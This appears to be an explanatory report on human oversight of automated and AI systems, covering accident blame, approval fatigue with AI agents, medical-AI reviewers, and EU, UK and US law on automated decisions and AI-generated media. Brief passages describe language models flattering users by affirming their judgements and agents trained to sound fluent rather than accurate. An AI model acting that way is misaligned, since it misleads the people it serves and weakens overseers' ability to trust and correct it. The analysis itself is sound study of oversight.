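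Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

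Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, and the final report makes Vasquez an imperfect example. She had a real chance to prevent the death but was watching a video. But the NTSB also found that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of monitoring automation, and research had long shown that people do badly at the task Uber gave her. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so any operator might have come to expect that nothing would happen. Vasquez was at fault, but it is striking that only she faced criminal charges.

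The overseer doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technician saw an error message that suggested the machine had not delivered a dose, so delivered more. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public only after months of investigation traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a widely publicised accident, when there is footage of an operator but no technical report.

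### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents create the same problems for ordinary office workers. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a database has to decide whether to let it read a file, run a command or delete a record.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make it nearly impossible for overseers to decide well. Agents request permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

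One explanation is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who lets an agent do the work gets less practice at it, knows less about what the agent has done and becomes less able to judge the next request. There may also be a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, a tired user who approves anything that sounds fluent will help produce an agent that sounds more fluent, whether or not it is more accurate.

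This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write or make decisions, not people whose job is to check the AI's work. Some of its evidence about coding agents is users' own accounts. The claim is plausible and consistent with Bainbridge's, but nobody has yet shown how quickly overseers of AI agents get worse, or whether they recover after a break.

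Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. This second reply is less persuasive, because a rapidly improving agent might also make fewer errors for people to catch.

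In a 2026 post about a feature that reduces permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic said that users approve 93% of these requests. The high rate could reflect approval fatigue, but users could also be reading every request and finding most of them harmless. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to stopping Claude Code while it works. The more frequent interruptions may mean that they are concentrating on the moments that matter, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt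 at the right ones.

### Does judging first help?

One popular remedy is for reviewers to form their own view before seeing the software's answer. In Green and Chen's experiment, this slightly improved people's forecasts. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would also help doctors notice that an AI system had stopped working.

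The researchers recruited 48 people in Germany, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it gave the right answer for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture on the screen that didn't match the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

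Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Judging each sound before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and on the last ten sounds, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become significantly less accurate. But the AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, so whenever they changed an answer to agree with it, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

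Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the system getting less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell earlier than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants had believed the claim of 96% accuracy and so doubted themselves when they disagreed with the system.

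The experiment seriously weakens the case for judging first, a remedy that many people recommend, but doesn't rule it out. The participants had no patient to examine and no other records to consult, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County who caught faulty scores. The AI also became unreliable far faster than it probably would in a hospital. Judging first may still preserve skill over several years, which a single session can't test.

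### Rotation, planted errors and escalation

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, including rotation, planted errors and limits on which actions need approval. They draw on earlier research for most of these but test none of them on people who oversee agents.

Rotation could mean moving reviewers between tasks or giving them regular breaks, and Mackworth's experiments support short periods of watching. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted wrong suggestions within a set of only 50 images, so rest alone is unlikely to prevent automation bias. Rotation could also mean having reviewers decide some cases without software to maintain their skill. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, the claimants whose cases she decides alone will get worse decisions. An office could avoid this by having her practise on old claims with known answers.

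Planting errors deals more directly with how rare real errors are. Airport scanners already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. Suppose the housing software gets one claim in 500 wrong and a caseworker signs 100 claims a day. About one real error a week will reach her. If her manager plants two a day, the total will rise to eleven a week, so looking for errors will seem worthwhile. After ten weeks, the manager will also know how many of the 100 planted errors the caseworker caught.

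The catch rate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If nobody thought of double-reported wages, a high rate won't show whether reviewers catch them. The office must also remove every planted error before a letter goes out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to discipline staff, who might then learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

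Selective escalation reduces the number of cases a person sees. In the earlier example of an office that reviewed only its riskiest tenth of decisions, the software's error rate was 20% in that tenth, compared with 4% overall. A reviewer who finds something wrong in one file in five has a better reason to stay alert, and the office can give her more time for each. A company that uses agents might let them read files freely but require a person's approval before they delete anything or spend money.

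Escalation fails when the software doesn't detect the need for human help, or detects it too late. Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg several times, which could have served as an early warning, but it identified an emergency only when a person had almost no time left to respond. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and redesigned its software to retain an object's path when the classification changed. These changes were probably more useful than a reminder to watch the road, because they did not depend on the operator's attention.

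### Oversight as a relation among people

All these remedies focus on one reviewer and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. She draws on research suggesting that professionals develop expertise through their dealings with one another, not just individually. Oversight would then depend on how a system's users get on with their colleagues, its developers and the people affected by the users' decisions.

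Software can weaken the first of these relationships. A caseworker unsure about a claim might once have asked a colleague. If a precise-looking score removes her doubt, she will not ask, and neither will learn anything. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Users preferred the models that did this, so they may also become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

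In the housing office, one caseworker may see a month of wages counted twice and correct it without much thought. If three caseworkers discuss such errors over lunch, they may realise that the same employer is involved each time. They can prevent further errors only if they know a developer who will listen and has the power to change the software.

Banks offers a theory in an opinion piece but does not test whether offices with stronger relationships catch more errors. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's mistakes or fail to communicate under pressure. On Flight 447, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while another pulled his back. Neither knew what the other was doing, and the controls gave them no physical sign of it.

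Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers help monitor the AI's results across many patients, because a doctor treating one patient at a time can't easily notice a gradual decline. If the system normally classifies 20% of heart sounds as abnormal and the figure drops to 5% in a week, a technician could spot the change without listening to the heart sounds, but would still need a doctor to establish whether the patients had changed or the system had failed.

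## What does the law require of the human?

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) sort existing rules by whether they require, encourage, discourage or prohibit a human in a decision. Many of these rules affect whether a person is involved without ever mentioning a loop. In the United States, for example, some software that advises doctors escapes regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice, which gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to the doctor. A rule that made a hospital liable for its doctors' mistakes but not for its software's would give the hospital a reason to remove the doctor.

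### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The best-known limit on full automation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing support would.

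An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person must be able to contest the decision with a human being, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in its commentary *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

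If a caseworker takes part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. An office that fits none of the exceptions can therefore try to avoid the article by having someone sign off on its decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that this gives organisations an incentive to add a token reviewer. In 2018, guidance from the EU's data protection authorities required oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator later warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

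Some of this guidance also treats agreeing with the software too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. The agreement rate is a poor test when the software is accurate. Suppose the software gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. A perfect reviewer would override those 20 and agree with it 98% of the time, while a reviewer who reads nothing would agree 100% of the time. If a regulator expected a 10% override rate, reviewers would have to change 100 decisions, and at least 80 of those changes would be mistakes.

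In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people about the use of their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers who had low ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours. The authority found that the software had also permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

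Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that low ratings led to only 126 of them in Europe in 2021 (Newsbeast, *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*). It also told reporters that people are now involved in these decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). For the permanent deactivations, much will depend on whether a person took part in the decisions at the time and what that person did.

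### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it less useful for companies to add a token human reviewer to an automated decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA would describe its method only in broad terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

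If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant could not have held anyone to Article 22. The bank could say that its employee had made the decision, but the employee could not explain a calculation she had never seen. SCHUFA had the calculation but said it had made no decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

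A housing office that buys scores from an outside firm therefore can't assume that a caseworker's signature takes those scores outside Article 22. But the Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply, so a lawyer could argue either way if caseworkers depart from one score in ten. A score that counts as a decision may still be lawful under one of the article's exceptions, and the Court left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

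### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less concerned with who made a decision than with whether a person could have stopped it. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software for deciding on public benefits, loans and jobs. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, an overseer must be able to:

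- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), an article on courts that use such software, explains that the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

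Article 14 mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a switch. A benefits office could comply without having anyone sign each refusal, as long as a trained supervisor could intervene. But the article requires a gate for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

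The list is more useful than simply requiring a human in the loop, because an inspector can check whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer is allowed to press it. Checking whether she would notice that something was wrong is harder. Green cites research that found automation bias can persist even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply to systems such as benefits software from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, people in the EU who want to challenge an automated refusal have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

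### Looser rules on automation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions. Organisations used to need explicit consent, a contract or legal authority to make these decisions. They now have more freedom unless they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, according to Mondaq's *Has Data Protection Compliance Become A Little Easier?*. For example, a company can rely on its own "legitimate interests". It must still tell people about the automated decision, let them contest it and offer human review, as Mills & Reeve notes.

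This allows an organisation to wait until after the decision to bring in a person. Software could reject the woman's housing claim at once, and she would have to ask for a review before a caseworker found the duplicated wages. Green objects that rights like this put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. Cigna, for example, expected few patients to appeal.

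The Act keeps the right to human review. Silkie Carlo, the director of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, therefore overstated the change when she told MPs and peers that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", as Computer Weekly reports. The Act also deals with token reviewers more directly than the GDPR does. It treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone sign off without considering the decision isn't enough. Organisations have little detail on what counts as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator was still preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

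In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may fully automate a decision. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Someone refused a loan today can argue that automation was not "necessary" because bank staff could have assessed her application, but the proposal would remove that argument. The proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties, and Mills & Reeve still described the existing right as current law in November 2026.

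### Informed and independent

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger protection through a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. On automated decisions, it concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says a reviewer should have enough knowledge and independence to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the software's result. He adds that the reviewer also needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

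This standard is hard to meet because a caseworker who sees a low score before she opens the file already has a hint about what to conclude. The office could hide the score until she has decided, but then she would have to do the whole assessment herself, and the software would save little work. Judging first also did not help the participants who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI system.

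The committee also had concerns that human review could not resolve. People often don't know that AI has affected a decision about them, so they may never ask for a review. Developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find a fault. The committee therefore wants legal duties on everyone who designs, develops or uses AI, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The government missed its deadline to respond and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

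### American laws and the people who do the reviewing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but state legislatures are writing rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and education. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, examines how these rules affect the workers who have to review the software's output.

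The weakest rules require only some human review. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", a phrase that could cover anything from a judge's careful study to a clerk's glance. Under some bills, a business that has a person review a document no longer has to disclose that it used AI. Khan calls this an escape clause, since even a cursory look would be enough. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, but this may not ensure careful review, since doctors also signed Cigna's refusals.

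Other bills would give workers authority over the software, usually through a right to reject, modify or override its output. A proposed federal law would let healthcare workers override a recommendation if they judged this best for the patient. A right to override is of limited use to a nurse whose manager penalises her for using it. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure addressed this by banning performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the software's recommendations, but the ban was later removed. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which would make it harder to use them as moral crumple zones.

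California signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone in September 2026. Such a ban raises the same problem as the word "solely" in Article 22, because an employer might comply by having a manager approve the software's choice. SB 947, a California bill on employment decisions that Khan described the month before, went further. It would let employers use algorithmic recommendations only to assist with decisions such as hiring and firing, and the reviewer would have to gather independent evidence about the worker. A manager who received an alert about an employee's poor performance would have to look at the employee's actual work, not just recheck the alert. The European Parliament also wants people to have the decisive say over dismissals and pay, and it asked the Commission for legislation in December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management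 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

The strictest rules reserve certain tasks for people. A 2025 Texas law prohibits insurers from using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including triage and care plans. These rules are easier to enforce than a requirement for meaningful review, because an inspector doesn't have to judge how carefully someone reviewed a decision, but they also prevent any benefit the software might have brought.

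Khan considers all these provisions hard-won protection against total automation, but warns that weak ones could leave workers monitoring machines, with less skill, less authority and eventually less pay. She expects detailed rules for each sector to protect workers best and sees union contracts as useful models.

### Forty-one policies

Ben Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 laws or proposed laws, eight sets of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about American risk scores. Twenty documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasised the discretion of the person using the software, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

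Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid, and they miss many of the most controversial systems because a judge or official already makes the final decision in those systems. Discretion lets people change results, but they often use it badly. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

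The policies that ask for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely. Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information herself. In the evidence he reviews, people who can disagree often override the software when it is right. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and in one study people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. Reviewers who try to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the software emphasises.

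Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad software easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS scores but allowed judges to use them because judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any.

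Human oversight also lets managers blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief disciplined them, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility because they had chosen to use the system.

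Later research, including the mid-Atlantic bail study, mostly supports the first criticism. But Green's conclusion is too broad if it means that reviewers can't help, because the call workers in Allegheny County, whom he mentions, limited the damage from faulty scores. There is less evidence for the second criticism. Green gives telling examples of officials who used human oversight to defend doubtful software, but he does not show how often they would have rejected the software without a reviewer.

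### Approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a system before using it. He does not want governments to remove reviewers and let the software run alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is so unjust that no degree of accuracy could excuse it. Green puts facial recognition by the police in this category. If the use is acceptable in principle, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its code and training data are open to examination. The two answers together suggest who should decide:

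| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

If people and software will share the work, the agency would then have to show that the combination improves decisions. Developers would begin with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring overrides after launch. None of the surveyed policies required testing people and software together before use.

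Finally, the agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

Calculating housing support mostly involves fixed rules, so the office in the earlier example might hope to place its software in the bottom left of the table. It would have to test the software first, which might expose the duplicated wages before the office refused any claimant. Robodebt would have had trouble at the same stage, because its advocates would have had to defend income averaging in public.

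The proposal has drawbacks. A small council may not have the staff or money for two rounds of experiments, and a useful system would arrive later. Elected representatives can also judge a system by its popularity, and so approve a bad one or reject a good one. In Green's table, people make the decisions when the software is untrustworthy, but people also make mistakes, and he does not ask an agency to prove that its existing staff are any better.

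### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues take no collective position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree with one another. They object that lawmakers often add a human without considering how the whole system will work. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers have made since the 1950s of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Because software is consistent and people are flexible, a lawmaker who reads such a list may expect a person working with software to be both consistent and flexible.

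A lawmaker may know what software and a caseworker can each do separately, but not how each will affect the other. Suppose software gets 4% of claims wrong, and a caseworker working at her own pace would recognise 90% of those errors. The lawmaker might expect only 0.4% of decisions to be wrong after her review. But with the software and a daily quota, she catches only 40% of its errors and makes 0.5% of its correct results wrong. Nearly 2.9% of the decisions are then wrong, about seven times as many as the lawmaker expected.

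Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system and to be clear about why the person is there. She may be there to correct errors, keep the system working in an emergency, justify a decision or take responsibility for it. She may also be there to protect someone's dignity, slow the system down or keep her job. These roles need different rules. Someone who corrects errors needs time and evidence, while someone who explains a refusal needs the reasons for it and some skill in talking to people. If a law gives one caseworker all of these roles, she may be unable to do any of them well.

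Crootof and colleagues look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for examples of how to regulate people and machines together. A nuclear regulator can examine the control room and the operators' training and working hours, as well as the reactor. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The final Act answers part of their criticism by requiring organisations to train and support overseers, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

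Their argument is narrower than Green's and easier to accept. It offers lawmakers a way to fix a human-review rule, whereas Green wants them to stop relying on such rules as the main safeguard.

### The case for human-review rules

The best defence of these rules is that a serious duty to review limits how fast an organisation can do harm, even if reviewers are no better than software at spotting errors. At its height, Robodebt started about as many reviews in a week as Centrelink had once done in a year. If the law had required an officer to obtain the real earnings before raising each debt, officers would have had to do roughly fifty times as many reviews to keep up that pace, and the agency would probably have issued far fewer debts. A duty merely to sign each letter would have slowed it much less.

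A human-review rule also gives people a requirement they can enforce. The patients suing Cigna can argue that a medical director had to decide whether their care was necessary. They do not first have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate, which would be hard without access to it. Article 22 applies to both government agencies and private companies, but Green's proposal covers only government agencies, so it would give patients no comparable claim against Cigna, a private company.

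Defenders can also accept much of the evidence against reviewers and still support review. Reviewers often fail because they lack time, information or authority, and a law can require employers to provide all three. The Allegheny County workers, for example, could check the original records. This argument is weaker for the bail judges, who had extra information and full authority but mostly made worse decisions. For decisions like theirs, a review rule needs a justification other than accuracy.

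A trial could test how much the conditions matter. A benefits office could process the same past claims in four ways: with software alone, with software and a quick signature, with software and a caseworker who has 20 minutes and the payslips, and with a caseworker alone. Investigators would then establish the right answers without knowing which method had produced each result. Because the claims were old, nobody would lose money because of the trial. If the caseworker with 20 minutes and the payslips clearly improved on the software, lawmakers should write those working conditions into the rules. If she did not, they could no longer defend the rules as a way to make decisions more accurate.

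Researchers could compare American states to test whether human-review rules encourage organisations to adopt bad software, which the trial would not show. Texas bans algorithmic denials of healthcare benefits, Washington requires a physician's review, and some other states have neither rule. If Green is right, insurers in states like Washington should adopt more faulty denial software than those in states with no rule, because a physician's signature makes the software easier to defend. The review requirement should reduce wrongful denials if its defenders are right. Researchers would have to check a random sample of denials themselves, since most patients never appeal.

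## Who must be involved when media are made with AI?

A regional publisher in Europe might want to report on all 300 town councils in its area, each of which meets once a month, but be unable to afford 300 reporters. Software could turn each council's minutes into an article and translate it into four other languages, producing 1,500 texts a month. At five cents a text, they would cost €75. If editors earning €30 an hour spent 20 minutes checking each text against the council's minutes, review would cost €15,000 a month, 200 times as much as producing them.

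The publisher therefore has a strong reason to leave the editor out. Labelling law, copyright, union contracts and newsroom policies give the publisher reasons to involve a person, but they differ on what that person has to do.

### What automation offers a publisher

Newsrooms have used software to write simple reports from structured data for nearly twenty years. *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper* (Davis and Attard, 2025) describes the news industry's later hopes that generative AI would let publishers produce more without spending more, and that new formats would win back audiences. Newsrooms have since tried AI for headlines, social media posts, summaries, translations and synthetic voices, and some have created AI newsreaders with their own social media profiles.

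Human review is less practical for personalised media than for translations. Suppose the publisher sends each of 10,000 subscribers a version that begins with the council's decisions about their street. Checking every version would take more than 3,300 hours a month, and each check would protect only one reader. Mistakes would also be harder to notice, because no two subscribers would have the same text to compare.

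The best argument for publishing without review is that many of these towns would otherwise get no coverage. Residents may be better off with a report that is occasionally wrong than with none, provided they know nobody has checked it. The argument is weaker for a paper that already sends a reporter and wants to save money by replacing them.

The savings also depend on how much the publisher cares about errors. Davis and Attard cite several studies in which the work of getting good copy out of AI, or fixing bad copy, could outweigh the time saved. A publisher that doesn't fix anything avoids this work, so automation is most profitable for the least careful publishers.

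### Label it or review it

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text was generated or manipulated by AI if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are separately exempt. Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026, unlike the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which were postponed.

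The law therefore doesn't require the publisher to employ an editor. It can publish all 1,500 texts unread if it labels them.

The European Commission (2026) explains the terms in its July guidelines. Text is "published" if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and the environment. The Commission gives an example that is almost the publisher's case, an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. A storm warning that AI writes for a weather service also needs a label if nobody has reviewed it. A fantasy novel doesn't need one, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it, so the most personalised news can fall outside the rule.

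Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body uses its authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. Correcting spelling, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving "cursory editorial approval" is not enough. If a second AI system edits articles and a person then checks the grammar, the publisher still has to label the articles.

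The exception also no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. The Commission's example of an exempt translation is one that a person has reviewed. If the publisher's editor approves each article in one language and software then translates it, the other four versions would probably each need either a reviewer who reads the language or a label.

The person or company with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find their identity and contact details easily. If an article wrongly accused a councillor of taking a bribe, the councillor would know whom to pursue, and the publisher could not simply blame a junior editor who had six minutes to read the piece. This gives the editor some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, at least in public, though the company could still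 discipline the editor.

For images, audio and video, human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. If the publisher illustrates an article with a realistic AI-generated picture of a council meeting that never took place, it must disclose this even if three editors approved the picture. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the Act relaxes only how the disclosure appears. A film, for example, might state in its opening credits that it uses a digital replica of a dead actor. Where a deepfake is both informative and creative, the Commission wants the standard label.

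This difference makes sense if the label is meant to keep people from mistaking a fabricated scene for a recording. An editor can verify the statements in a text, but a fabricated scene is still fabricated after an editor has checked it.

### A review that leaves no record

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 50. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission (2026) published the final version on 10 June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

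Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories already working under media law and editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. All others must have a policy that names who is editorially responsible and outlines the measures and staff they use to review texts before publication. They don't have to document the review of any individual text.

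An inspector who asks whether anyone read a particular article may therefore find no record. Logging every check would burden small publishers, and editors' notes might reveal a journalist's sources. But without records, the Commission's distinction between substantive and cursory review is difficult to enforce, because a careful reading that finds no errors leaves the article unchanged, just as a click to approve it would.

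The inspector can also use the outline of staff for a cruder test. If the publisher has one editor who works 150 hours a month, she has at most six minutes for each of the 1,500 texts. In that time she can't check names, votes and sums of money against the record of a long meeting. The inspector can use this calculation to show that a review was impossible, but not to detect that an editor skipped a review she had time to do.

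Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Companies that put an AI system on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks required by a separate part of Article 50, but this grace period does not cover the labels. Text that AI wrote before August also needs a label if a publisher releases it afterwards.

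The guidelines are newer than the duty. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The other language versions were on the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page by early November. The guidelines are a first interpretation, and the Commission may revise them in light of court rulings.

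### How much of a work must be human?

American copyright law requires that a person create the work, and checking it does not count as creating it. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his system, the Creativity Machine, made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

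The appeals court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) reports. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, and the justices could still take up the question in another case.

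Thaler's case was easy in one respect, because a machine had made the picture alone. Most people who use AI contribute something, and it is harder to decide how much is enough for copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office's January 2025 report concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". An artist might meet this test if her own drawing is still visible in the result, or if she creatively rearranges or alters what the software produced.

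Writing a prompt does not meet the US Copyright Office's requirement for human authorship. The Office used an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe as an example. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* notes that the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under the robe. The picture also included a human hand nobody had asked for. Because the system had made those choices, the Office reasoned that the person who wrote the prompt had not controlled the picture's creative expression. It also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times changes this, since each revision only produces another result to accept or discard.

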